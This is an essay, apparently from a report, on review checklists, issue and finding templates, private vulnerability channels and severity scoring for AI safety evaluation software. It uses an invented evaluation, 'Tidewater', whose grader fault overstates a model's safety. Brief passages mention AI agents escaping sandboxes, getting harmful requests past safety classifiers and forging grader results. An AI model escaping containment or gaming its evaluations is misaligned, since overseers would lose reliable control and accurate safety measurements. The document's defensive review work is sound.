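Checklists might matter more to people who seldom review code. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested this almost by accident in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance*. They hired 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed the results of 67, of whom 72% turned out not to review code regularly. Each developer reviewed a small change with three faults and two large changes with nine and ten faults, all to jEdit, an open-source text editor.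 The developers were asked to report only faults in how the program worked, so the study did not single out security faults.

One group worked without guidance. A second had an 18-item checklist with at least one item relevant to each fault. The third had a guided version that went through the code one class and method at a time, highlighted the part to examine and showed only the items that applied to it. Developers in this group had to mark each item as checked before moving on. The table gives the average share of faults each group found.

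| Code change | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large, A | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large, B | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All three | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |

All the groups did badly, which limits what the experiment can show. On each change, the typical developer in every group found no faults. Developers also struggled with questions about what the code did, averaging 1.45 correct answers out of 4 on one of the large changes. More than half had already worked over eight hours that day.

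Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues compared each kind of checklist with no guidance on the three changes, measuring both the share of faults found and the number found per minute. Two of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level. The guided checklist raised the share of faults found in the small change, and the ordinary checklist raised the number found per minute in large change B. Chance alone would often produce one such result in twelve comparisons, and the guided checklist's advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed for factors such as stress and review time. They conclude that they can't claim a strong relationship between guidance and performance.

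The guided checklist slowed reviewers down, and its benefit is less clear. Reviewers using it took 82 minutes on average over the three changes, compared with 51 minutes without guidance and 52 with the ordinary checklist. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suspect that step-by-step control suits short, detailed reviews but overwhelms reviewers in long ones, where they need to decide for themselves how to proceed.

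The developers' poor understanding of the code probably matters most for AI safety software. A reviewer who doesn't understand how an evaluation passes a model's output to its grader won't find the fault just because a checklist item points to the right part of the code. An hour with the person who wrote the code, or a plain description of what each part does, may be a better use of time than a longer checklist.

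### Earlier experiments on inspections

Braz and colleagues summarise two experiments from the 1990s as finding no significant difference between using a checklist and reading ad hoc, which means however the reviewer likes. At the time, many companies used formal inspections, in which several people read a document separately, often a specification of what the software should do, and then met to combine their findings. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared ways of reading such specifications. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, independently repeated the comparison with materials the original researchers supplied. Some reviewers read ad hoc, some used a checklist, and some followed a scenario, a procedure for finding one class of fault.

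In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, a version of the experiment with professional developers, Porter and Votta argue that both ad hoc reading and checklists leave reviewers without a systematic way to search. A checklist can tell a reviewer to look for missing error handling without explaining how to find it. Scenarios are meant to explain how, but the evidence for them is mixed. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite two experiments from 2004 in which reviewers with a scenario did better than those with a checklist, and two others, from 2004 and 2009, that did not support the benefit of explicit strategies. They also note that reviewers seem to accept checklists more readily.

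Experiments with students have had mixed results. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), Akinola and Osofisan had students review code through a shared online system. Students found about 43% of the faults when they read ad hoc and 35% with a checklist, and those with the checklist reported slightly more false alarms. Neither difference was significant. According to Braz and colleagues, Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates discovered more faults with a checklist and raised half as many false alarms. Rong and colleagues also concluded that checklists helped guide students through a review.

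The results may disagree because the material and the checklists differed, or by chance, because the groups were small. Checklists might also help students more than professionals, because students may not know which faults are common and can learn this from the checklist. This is a reason to use checklists when volunteers new to evaluation work review AI safety software, as in Arcadia Impact's cohorts. But the Indian developers also had little review experience, and they gained little from checklists.

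Authors may benefit from checklists as well. Braz and colleagues cite a study by Smarjov of organisations that invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities through HackerOne. The likelihood of someone finding a new vulnerability was 2.92 times higher if the organisation had not followed the OWASP checklist while writing the code. Careful organisations are more likely to use checklists, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference. Still, the result gives some support to Inspect Evals' decision to keep a checklist for authors to use on their own work.

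### The surgical checklist

Surgeons and nurses have tried checklists on a far larger scale than programmers. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist, which a team works through in three phases. *Surgical checklists* credits it with cutting deaths after major surgery by 47% and complications by 36%. These figures come from a pilot at eight sites around the world that compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, so the checklist also gets credit for anything else that improved at the same time.

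The Canadian province of Ontario rapidly adopted the checklist under a mandate in 2010. Mortality fell by only 8.5%, according to *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, and the change was not statistically significant. The same checklist achieved much more in a pilot.

*International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* attributes the weak result to a lack of organised implementation, and contrasts Ontario with South Carolina, where a sustained statewide effort went with a 22% fall in mortality. A study of a Chilean hospital, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact*, proposes that checklists expose hospitals whose care has not yet reached a high standard, which would leave less to gain where care is already good. Yet the Chilean researchers considered their own hospital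 comparable to those in developed countries, and patients there had almost 30% lower odds of dying after the checklist arrived. (Death after surgery is rare enough that the ratio of probabilities would be almost the same.)

*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study that provides stronger evidence than most before-and-after studies. It covered more than five million hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014, and the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical mortality. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the rest of the programme. The title of a review of 25 studies summarises the overall pattern: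 *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*.

Surgical checklists do a different job from the ones in the code review experiments. A surgical item often reminds the team to do something they already know how to do, such as giving antibiotics at the right time. An item on a code review checklist usually tells the reviewer what to look for, and a reviewer can remember to look and still miss it. The surgical checklist may also work indirectly by encouraging people to speak to one another, which doesn't help a lone code reviewer.

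In AI safety software, trying to reach an outside address from inside a sandbox before each run is close to a surgical checklist item, because anyone can do it and the result is clear. Judging whether a grader measures the right thing is closer to code review. The surgical evidence therefore gives some reason to expect that a short pre-run checklist for sandboxes would help, provided that the people running the tests carry out the steps. In the Irregular incidents, an operator could have relied on the instructions and ticked "no internet access" in good faith.

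### What each study tested

The table sets the studies against the possible benefits of a checklist.

| Evidence | Directing attention | Preventing omissions | Record and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues | Yes. The instruction worked, and the checklists added no clear gain | Only weakly, because the code was short | No |
| Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues | Yes. Gains were small and uneven | Yes, through the guided checklist, with no clear gain overall | No |
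| Inspection and student experiments | Yes. Results were mixed | Not separately from attention | No |
| Surgical studies | Not separately from other effects | Yes, together with teamwork. Gains were large in some places and absent in others | No |

The last column is empty because none of these researchers studied whether an outsider could learn from a completed checklist what the reviewer had examined. This gap matters for AI safety software, where the record may be the main reason to use a checklist. A developer who relies on somebody else's sandbox wants to know whether anyone tested the connections, and a completed checklist should show that.

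In Braz and colleagues' experiment, the website pressed participants to answer every checklist item, yet some turned to the checklist only after they had finished reviewing. Their answers would look the same as those of someone who had used each item to search the code, so a completed checklist may not show how the review was done. A record is more trustworthy if it includes evidence from the test, such as the error message it produced.

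Asking the same questions about every project isn't enough to make the projects comparable, since two reviewers may answer the same item differently. In the experiments, researchers could tell which reviewers were right because they counted faults they had planted or already knew about. A reviewer of a new evaluation suite has no list of known faults to check answers against.

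## What do issue templates contribute?

Reviewers use checklists to look for faults and issue templates to report them. Maintainers use templates to get the details they need in the first message, without follow-up questions. Researchers have tried to measure the benefit, mostly by how long issues take to close, and their results disagree. The studies below all cover ordinary open-source or scientific software, so they apply to AI safety software only by analogy.

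### From free text to forms

GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, introduced issue templates in February 2016. Its announcement, *Issue and Pull Request templates*, presented them as a remedy for reports that lack important details. A maintainer saves a text file called ISSUE_TEMPLATE in the project's repository. When someone opens an issue, the text box already contains the file's text, usually headings such as "Steps to reproduce" with a line of explanation under each. The reporter can write under the headings or delete them and write something else.

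GitHub later added issue forms, which give maintainers more control. The maintainer lists the fields in a structured file, and GitHub turns it into a web page with text boxes, menus and tick boxes. If the maintainer marks a field as required, nobody can submit the form while that field is empty. When someone submits the form, GitHub posts the answers as an ordinary issue.

In *To Follow or Not to Follow*, Li, Yu and colleagues read the templates of popular GitHub projects. Of the projects with issue templates, 85% asked about the reporter's environment (such as the software version and operating system), 82% asked for steps to reproduce the problem, and 73% asked what the reporter had expected and what had happened. Only 0.4% asked how severe the problem was. That may suit projects whose maintainers set their own priorities, but a review finding needs a severity rating.

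The researchers also emailed a survey to 2,500 people who use templates and received 205 replies, so the answers may come from people with strong views. Among the respondents, 91% of contributors and 85% of maintainers agreed that templates collect more relevant information. Contributors complained most often about irrelevant questions and too many fields, and one wrote that a template "turns it into a big chore to report a simple thing". Maintainers complained that reporters ignore the template and that an ideal one is hard to write.

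### Why the studies disagree

Sülün (2023), in *An empirical analysis of issue templates on GitHub*, examined 350 templates and more than 1.9 million issues from 100 large projects. Issues closed faster and drew fewer comments if the project had a template when they were opened. The journal version, *An empirical analysis of issue templates usage in large-scale projects on github*, gives a resolution time of 381 days without a template and 103 days with one. Issues were resolved even faster when projects used the newer forms.

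The journal version describes this as a comparison of projects with and without templates, but 99 of the 100 projects had one, so the group without templates would have contained a single project. The thesis refers to issues "created when the project has an issue template", which suggests that the comparison was mostly between earlier and later issues in the same projects.

Such a comparison can mislead because recent issues that will take years to close are still open. Suppose a project receives ten issues a year, of which nine close after 30 days and the tenth takes five years. Among issues from long ago, all ten have closed, after an average of about 210 days. Among issues from the last five years, the slow ones are still open, so researchers who count only closed issues would find an average of 30 days. If the project had adopted a template five years ago, the template would appear to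 have cut the time by 86% even if it had no effect. Projects also change in other ways as they age. For example, their teams grow, and many have begun to close inactive issues automatically. A few headings seem unlikely to have saved 278 days, and some of the gap probably comes from the age of the issues.

Li, Yu and colleagues compared the 12 months before each project adopted a template with the 12 months after, looking for a sudden change at adoption or a change in the trend. They controlled for project age, popularity, team size and the number of open tasks. Incoming issues fell by about 4% at adoption and then by roughly 3% a month. Comments per issue also fell slightly. The time taken to close issues didn't change suddenly at adoption, but it had been falling by about 3% a month before and rose by about 3% a month afterwards.

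The researchers suspect that templates discourage invalid issues, such as questions and duplicates, which maintainers close quickly. If five issues take 1, 1, 10, 20 and 60 days to close, the median is 10 days. If a template stops the two one-day issues, the median of the rest is 20 days, though no issue took longer to close. The template may also deter people from reporting real faults, and the number of issues would fall in either case. Projects also choose when to adopt a template. If they tend to do so when they are getting unusually many issues, the number of issues would probably have fallen anyway.

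Both sets of measurements can therefore be correct. In a third study, the result depended on the period. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A first look at bug report templates on GitHub*, compared 18,058 bug reports that used a template with 45,047 that didn't, all from the same 99 projects. By 2020 the typical project took 54 days to resolve a report with a template and 68 days without one. In 2016, 2017 and 2018, however, reports with a template took longer.

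The slowest reports in this study show the same problem of age. The share that took more than 200 days was almost the same with a template (11.8%) as without one (11.3%). Reports with a template were more likely to take between 200 and 400 days (8.0% against 5.1%) and less likely to take longer (3.8% against 6.2%), as one would expect if many of them were too recent to have taken more than 400 days. The study also counted a report as using the template if it contained a single item from it, so a report would count if a careful reporter had written "Expected behavior" unprompted.

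In *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem*, Alam, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied Galaxy, a web-based system for scientific data analysis. Closed issues containing a checklist (a list of boxes to tick) had taken a median of 105 days, compared with 14 days for the others. Some checklists may come from a template, but maintainers also use them to split large jobs into steps, and large jobs take longer. The comparison, which the researchers call descriptive, leaves out open issues and doesn't adjust for job size, so it doesn't establish that checklists slow work down.

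In the Galaxy data, half of the closed issues closed within about 15 days, but the mean was 164 days because one in ten took more than 497 days. A template that affected only a few very old issues could therefore change the mean a great deal without changing the median.

| Study | Comparison | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sülün | Issues from times with and without a template | Later issues closed sooner | Whether the template was the reason |
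| Li, Yu and colleagues | The year before adoption and the year after | Whether activity changed around adoption | Whether the missing issues were worthless |
| Li, Yan and colleagues | Reports with and without template items in the same projects | How the two kinds of report fared over the years | Whether the template or the reporter made the difference |
| Alam and colleagues | Galaxy issues with and without checklists | Issues with checklists stayed open longer | Whether the checklist delayed them |

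### The details that help

How quickly a maintainer closes an issue is a poor measure of a review. A maintainer can misunderstand a correct finding and close it in a minute, and a serious fault in a sandbox may deserve months of work. A finding should let the maintainer understand the fault without asking further questions, and two of the studies have evidence on which details do that.

Alam and colleagues ran a further analysis that included open issues and controlled for other features of each issue. At any given moment, an open issue that mentioned an error was about 21% more likely to close than a comparable one that didn't. The figure was 16% for issues with a block of code and 10% for those that described how to reproduce the problem. Mentioning the software version or the reporter's system made no clear difference, and longer issues were less likely to close. These are associations,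 and faults that are easy to fix may also be easier to describe. The results do suggest that evidence of the fault matters more than a completed form, though a review finding still needs to name the version it applies to.

In *BRQGen*, Sungur, Köşüş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,073 follow-up questions that maintainers had asked about 427 incomplete reports in two projects, the Brave web browser and the home automation system Home Assistant. They marked whether the project's template had already requested each piece of information, then tested how many of the questions a language model would also generate. One model generated 63.9% of the questions that the templates covered, 45.7% of the others and 51.8% overall, which implies that the templates covered only about a third of the questions. The study selected reports that had needed follow-up questions, so it can't show how many questions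 the templates had prevented.

Blank fields caused delays too. One Home Assistant user left the example configuration field empty when reporting that a media player showed the wrong status during spoken messages. A maintainer asked for an example four weeks later. The user answered the next day, and the maintainers found the cause two days after that.

### A form for requesting a review

The US Geological Survey runs some reviews of its scientific software through the issue tracker. Under its *Types of Software Review*, the author opens an issue, links the files, adds a label for the type of review and assigns the issue to a reviewer. The reviewer responds in the same issue and says when the review is complete, so the request and the result stay together, as they do in a journal's public review issues.

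The labels separate jobs that need different people. Any trusted person can do an administrative security review, which checks for passwords, personal data and internal addresses in the files and, if the author is publishing the project's history, in that too. A code review needs a programmer. A domain review needs a scientist who can compare the software's output with known results. For an evaluation suite, the domain reviewer would be someone who knows the skill or danger under test. A request worded only as "please review" will probably attract a programmer instead.

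The form below adds the points that a review of AI safety software has to settle. It covers only the technical request; payment, access and publication rights belong in the terms of engagement. The example is Tidewater, an invented test in which an AI agent searches a practice network for a hidden code word.

| Field | What the requester writes | Tidewater example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The commit and the settings used in real runs | Commit 7c41e09, with the settings file from the May runs |
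| Type of review | The kind of knowledge the reviewer needs | Domain review by a security tester who can read Python |
| Claim | A statement that the reviewer could show to be false | The grader passes a run if, and only if, the agent found the code word |
| Use | The decision that depends on the claim | The developer adds safeguards to any model that passes 30% of runs |
| Environment | How to get a working copy, and what it needs | A ready-made container, one test machine and the logs of 120 runs |
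| Scope | What to examine, and what to leave out and why | The grader and task files. Another firm is testing the sandbox |
| Known problems | Faults the maintainers already know about | Two tasks run out of time on slow machines |
| Conflicts | The requester's interest, and a question about the reviewer's | The requester wrote the grader. Have you worked for us or on Tidewater? |
| Replies | Where to send findings, and by when | The public tracker, or the private address for anything open to misuse, by 30 June |

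The "Use" field is easy to leave out because everyone on the requester's team knows the answer. But an outsider who doesn't know about the 30% threshold can't tell whether an error of five percentage points matters.

### A form for a finding

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026) asks more of people who report faults than most projects do. Its maintainers say on the project page that they accept code changes only from people they have already approved. Anyone else who finds a fault raises an issue and uploads the logs of a run that demonstrates it, which the maintainers use to judge the fault's severity and cause.

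Logs are particularly useful for AI evaluations because a model may answer differently each time. A maintainer who repeats the run may not see the problem, but the log records the prompt, reply and score that led to the complaint. Logs can also contain passwords or private test questions, so the reporter should check them before submitting the issue, much as the Geological Survey checks files before publication.

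Here is a finding form filled in for Tidewater.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The grader rejects a correct code word if the agent puts it in quotation marks |
| Version and environment | Commit 7c41e09, in the supplied container with the May settings |
| Claim affected | "The grader passes a run if, and only if, the agent found the code word." False |
| Steps to reproduce | Give the grader the reply HERON-42 for task 17, and it passes. Give it the same reply in quotation marks, and it fails |
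| Expected result | Both replies pass |
| Logs | Nine of the 120 supplied runs, with the line in each where the agent states the code word |
| Severity, with reason | High. The grader passed 31 runs (26%), but 40 (33%) were correct. The model is above the 30% threshold and looks safer than it is |
| Confidence | High that the grader rejects quoted replies. Medium on the figure of 33%, because one person read the logs |
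| Suggested fix | Remove quotation marks before comparing, add both replies and a wrong one to the grader's tests, and grade the stored runs again |
| Safe to publish? | Yes. It doesn't help anyone to cheat or break in |

An ordinary bug form would have collected the steps to reproduce the problem and the software version. The maintainer might have filed the problem as a formatting fault and fixed it some months later. The severity entry is more persuasive because it cites the threshold in the request form and gives the direction of the error. The confidence entry helps the maintainer decide where to spend time. The rejected reply is not in doubt, but someone should reread the nine logs before changing the published result.

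The suggested fix includes a test with a wrong reply because a maintainer who loosens a strict grader can easily make it too lax, and the test would catch that.

Finding forms record only faults. If a reviewer checks ten claims and disputes one, the tracker shows only the disputed one. The *External Review Packet Template* also covers the other checks. It comes from Protective Computing, which publishes a software specification and invites outsiders to review it. The template has a findings table like the one above, but the reviewer must also state the version, the method, the evidence examined, the claims confirmed, the claims disputed and what remains unknown. It has spaces for anything the reviewer could not verify and for limits on publication. It is one project's design, not a standard, but other projects can copy it as a closing entry for the whole review. For Tidewater, the reviewer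 might write that they confirmed that the agent can reach the code word in 28 of the 30 tasks, disputed the claim about the grader, and did not test the two tasks with known time problems.

A paid reviewer can reasonably complete every field. A volunteer who notices something odd while using the software probably won't, and the complaints that Li, Yu and colleagues collected suggest that a long form would drive some volunteers away. The form for volunteers could require only the version, a description and a log. Maintainers could then ask for the rest, as one contributor in the survey proposed. They should ask quickly, because some reporters will probably have left their computers if the question comes hours later. Among Home Assistant reporters who replied, Sungur and colleagues found a median reply time of about half an hour when the question came within an hour of the report, and almost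 ten hours when it came after more than four.

Required fields also lead people who don't know the answer to type something just to get past them, so each field should accept "unknown". For severity and confidence in particular, a blank is better than a guess that readers could mistake for a judgement.

### Findings that need a private channel

Anyone can read an issue in a public tracker as soon as the reporter submits it. That is harmless for Tidewater's quotation marks, but not for an unrepaired hole in a sandbox. An AI agent with web access could read the issue too, much as OpenAI's agents drew on the published paper about ExploitGym. Reporters should use a private channel for:

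- a way out of a sandbox, or from one sandbox into another;
- wording that gets harmful requests past a safeguard classifier;
- a way to forge a grader's results;
- logs that contain private test questions, working attack code or passwords;
- evidence that a test has reached a real organisation's systems.

Most projects don't make it easy to report vulnerabilities privately. Since 2019, GitHub has encouraged maintainers to add a file called SECURITY.md, which gives an email address or form for private reports. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (Kanaji, Reid and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found the file in only 7% of projects. The paper also classifies 521 public issues about the file, 414 of which asked maintainers to add it. Of those requests, 250 came through huntr.dev, a platform that pays people for finding vulnerabilities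 in open-source software. Many of these people had presumably found a vulnerability and had nowhere private to report it.

People may not find a private channel even when a project has one. Kanaji and colleagues describe reporters who couldn't tell whether to follow the file or use GitHub's own vulnerability-reporting button. Among the projects with issue templates that Li, Yu and colleagues studied, fewer than 6% warned reporters not to disclose vulnerabilities in a public issue. A maintainer can put that warning at the top of the public form, with a link to one private address, and use the same fields for private reports.

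A private report can also get lost, so the maintainer should confirm receipt and agree on a publication date. Security researchers commonly allow about 90 days. Other users of the software may need a warning sooner, since one fault can affect several companies, as it did in Irregular's test environments. Once the fault is fixed, the maintainer can publish the finding in the tracker, where later reviewers will look for it.

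### Machine-written reports

A form discourages careless reports partly because filling it in takes effort. A language model can complete every field in seconds, including plausible reproduction steps and an invented error message. The maintainer then has to investigate to find out that the fault doesn't exist.

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into many other products, had paid for vulnerability reports since 2019. In January 2026 the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced on his blog that the payments would stop at the end of the month. By his account, more than 15% of reports had described a real vulnerability in earlier years, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. He blamed AI-written reports, but he also thought human-written ones had become worse. The payments probably contributed, since a reporter loses little by sending ten doubtful claims in the hope that one earns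 money. Stenberg had also praised a researcher who used AI tools to find many genuine faults in curl, so a ban on machine-written reports would risk losing valid findings.

Language models can also add errors to reports of real faults. Sungur and colleagues cite an experiment by Akyol and colleagues, who used a model to improve real bug reports without consulting their writers. The share of reports containing wrong information rose from 2.9% to 13.7%. If a reviewer asks a model to tidy up a finding, the model could add a false step without the reviewer noticing.

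More required fields won't solve this, because a model can fill them in too. Maintainers can ask for evidence that they can check quickly, such as a short test that fails on the stated commit. For Tidewater, that test would give the grader HERON-42 with and without quotation marks. It takes a few seconds to run, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the report. Logs give weaker protection because a model can invent them. A maintainer who receives only a log from an unknown reporter should repeat at least one of the runs before changing a published score.

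## How are review findings turned into scores?

Maintainers can learn what to repair from a list of findings. A developer choosing between two sandboxes also wants to know which is safer, and a manager may want a pass or fail. Reviewers can turn findings into such answers in several ways, each of which loses different information.

### Five kinds of score

The simplest method, which Zhu and colleagues used for their checklist, gives one point per satisfied item, so a serious fault lowers the score no more than a trivial one.

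A short severity scale, such as the one Trail of Bits used for the safetensors library, rates each finding separately, so readers have to decide what three medium findings mean for the whole project.

In a weighted total, such as OpenSSF Scorecard's, some items count for more than others.

A maturity level describes how far a team has got with a practice. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels, from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading".

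In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose grades from A (best) to F (worst) for the policies in which AI companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptably low.

### Eight judgements and a formula

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the most widely used standard for rating the severity of security flaws. In version 3.1, a reviewer makes eight judgements about a flaw, and a formula converts them into a score from 0 to 10.

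Suppose reviewers read test transcripts on a web page that displays a model's replies without removing any code. A reply could contain a script, which would run in the browser of anyone who opened the transcript. This kind of flaw is called cross-site scripting. The table shows the usual CVSS answers for it and the number assigned to each.

| Judgement | Possible answers | Answer for the transcript page | Number |
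|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Any network, a neighbouring network, the same machine, physical contact | Any network | 0.85 |
| How complex is it? | Low, high | Low | 0.77 |
| What access rights does the attacker need first? | None, low, high | None | 0.85 |
| Does another person have to do something? | None, required | Required: someone opens the transcript | 0.62 |
| Does the harm cross a security boundary (scope)? | Unchanged, changed | Changed: the fault is in the website, the harm in the reader's browser | Selects the formula |
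| Loss of confidentiality | None, low, high | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of integrity (unauthorised changes) | None, low, high | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability | None, low, high | None | 0 |

This combination was the second most common in the US National Vulnerability Database in January 2021. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, counted it 5,572 times among 73,446 vulnerabilities. The calculation follows NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*:

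1. Combine the three losses: 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.3916.
2. Convert the result into an impact score, using the version for changed scope: 7.52 × (0.3916 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.3916 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 2.727.
3. Work out how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835.
4. Add the two and multiply by 1.08, which gives 6.007. Cap the result at 10 and round up to the next tenth, which gives 6.1.

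Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, so the flaw is Medium. But if the page loads each new transcript automatically while a reviewer leaves it open all day, someone could reasonably argue that the attack requires no action from anyone. Scoring it that way changes 0.62 to 0.85, so the third step gives 3.887 and the total becomes 7.143, which rounds up to 7.2. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, so a team that repairs High findings first would now put this one at the front of the queue. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) found in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* that professional users disagree about this judgement.

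### What the formula rests on

The constants in the CVSS formula, such as 7.52, come from fitting it to expert opinion, not from a theory. In 2014 and 2015, the experts who maintain CVSS sorted a set of real vulnerabilities into five severity levels and set a target range of scores for each level. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each vulnerability in its range. The mathematicians couldn't find one that worked in every case, so the specification allows a score to fall up to 0.5 points outside its range, which it calls an "acceptable deviation".

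Critics object to the numbers in the formula. Wunder and colleagues quote a 2018 critique in which Spring and others say the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified". FIRST doesn't explain why an attack from a neighbouring network is worth 0.62, or why one term has an exponent of 15. In the transcript example, that term subtracts about a millionth of a point. It can subtract up to about 0.6 points, but only when the attacker causes near-total loss. The more serious objection is that "low" and "high" are only ranked labels. Multiplying the numbers assigned to them assumes a known distance between the labels, which nobody has measured.

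Mell and colleagues agree that such arithmetic is usually invalid, but argue that it is acceptable if people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities. To test the ranking, they had twelve members of the group that maintains CVSS compare 66 common types of vulnerability, two at a time. They merged the answers into one ranking with a voting procedure, then searched for the scores that fitted this ranking and were closest to the CVSS scores. The CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, and 65 of the 66 types were in the right severity band.

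The result shows that the formula reproduces the maintainers' collective opinion, but not that the opinion is right. The 66 types account for 90% of the vulnerabilities in the database, but nobody has tested the other 2,430 combinations that score above zero. Spring, lead author of the 2018 critique, co-authored this study and was one of the twelve experts, so the defence of the formula doesn't come only from people who liked it.

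One of the twelve people had entered every comparison backwards. The researchers noticed because that person's answers disagreed with the others' 82% of the time, and they reversed the answers. When a lone reviewer forgets whether 10 is good or bad, there are no other scores to compare against, so every form should state the direction of the scale.

If CVSS scores are good only for ranking, reviewers shouldn't add or average them. Three findings of 3.0 add up to 9.0, which is a Critical score, but three Low flaws are not as dangerous as one Critical flaw.

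CVSS is also a poor fit for much AI safety software, because it gives a score of zero to any flaw that causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The grader fault in Tidewater exposes no data and interrupts no service, so a reviewer who followed CVSS would probably score it 0.0, even though it made a model look safer than it was. In 2021, Spring and colleagues similarly criticised CVSS for ignoring consequences for human life, such as those of a flaw in a medical device.

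### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST replaced the formula in version 4.0, and its *cvss v40 user guide* (2023) describes the changes. Instead of judging scope, reviewers now rate the harm to the vulnerable system and the harm to other systems separately. A new judgement covers conditions that must already hold in the target for an attack to work. User interaction now has a passive and an active form, so the reviewer of the transcript page would have a middle option. Reviewers make eleven judgements in all.

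*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), which applies the new version to add-ons for AI agents, explains the calculation. A program uses the eleven answers to set a level on each of six scales, and a table gives a score for each of the 270 possible combinations of levels. That score is for the worst flaw in the combination, so the program lowers it for milder ones. Experts ranked the combinations by comparing them, a method that *The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021) had proposed for this purpose.

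The table still records expert opinion, but more openly than an equation with an unexplained exponent. *cvss v4*, from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further by turning the system into decision tables that produce only a severity rating, with no number. Many organisations haven't moved to the new version. In August 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) still described version 3 as the most widely used.

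### Maturity levels

The maturity matrix of Kim and colleagues rates an entire AI system and the work that went into it, whereas CVSS rates a single flaw. The matrix divides a system's life into seven stages, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring the finished system, and divides each stage into topics. Each topic has one row for the process and one for the outcome, and each row describes the four levels. For example, when rating whether the system suits the organisation, the process is Lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is Lagging if the existing way is better in every relevant respect.

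The upper levels are harder to tell apart. In that process row, Intermediate and Industry-Leading both describe a team that has considered how the system fits existing work and has approval for it. The only difference is that Intermediate leaves "some room for improvement", which two reviewers could easily judge differently. Levels that describe things a reviewer can observe would avoid this. Here is an invented pair of rows for a sandbox's isolation:

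| | Lagging | Basic | Intermediate | Industry-Leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Nobody has tried to get out | The team tried once, at set-up | A script tries every route before each run | As Intermediate, and an outsider repeats the test each year |
| Outcome | An outside address answers | No outside address answers, but another sandbox does | Nothing outside answers | As Intermediate, and the run stops if the firewall fails |

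A team whose careful tests have just found an open route would score Industry-Leading on process and Lagging on outcome, and averaging the two scores would hide both results.

After filling in the matrix, the reviewer gives the whole system one of four results, in language taken from financial auditing:

- The reviewer had too little access to judge.
- The reviewer had enough access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
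- The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
- The system meets best practice.

All topics count equally. The reviewer then writes the recommendations that the report template requires, taking them from the next level up in the matrix. On a later visit, the reviewer can check whether the organisation followed them.

The result for too little access is the part most worth copying, because a developer can't get a middling grade by withholding the logs. OpenSSF Scorecard, by contrast, leaves a check out of its average if it finds too little evidence, so missing evidence can raise a project's score. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification for version 4.0, a reviewer who knows nothing about current threats or the user's own environment assumes the worst about them. For a sandbox, assuming the worst is the safer choice when the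 reviewer had access but ran out of time.

Kim and colleagues tried their method on a private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed eleven people and found problems with both. The company's designers had built something "no one was asking for", and it never went into use. A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected applicants but had no way to find out.

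The trial was a weak test of the scoring. The researchers wrote the first version of the matrix after interviewing staff about the tagging tool, then applied it to that same tool. They didn't collect either system's data or performance results, so they could hardly test the outcome rows. Six outside experts who saw a ten-minute presentation were mostly positive, but three expected errors from sources such as inconsistent judgements between reviewers. Part of the funding came from a research centre sponsored by PwC, a firm that sells assurance services.

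### Letter grades

Alaga and colleagues' rubric has seven criteria. Two concern whether a company's safety framework would work if the company followed it (credibility and robustness). Three concern whether the company is likely to follow it (feasibility, compliance, and whether the staff responsible have enough resources and autonomy). The last two, transparency and external scrutiny, determine how far outsiders can check these things. The criteria are divided into 21 indicators, such as whether empirical evidence supports the commitments.

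An A means that further improvement would be marginal, and an F means that almost every part needs improving. Experts could assign the grades by survey, or in an audit with access to confidential information. They could also use a Delphi study, in which they grade separately, read one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them and grade again. The paper illustrates the rubric only on hypothetical frameworks. According to the paper, graders may also struggle to tell the middle grades apart, and subjective judgements could make the grades inconsistent.

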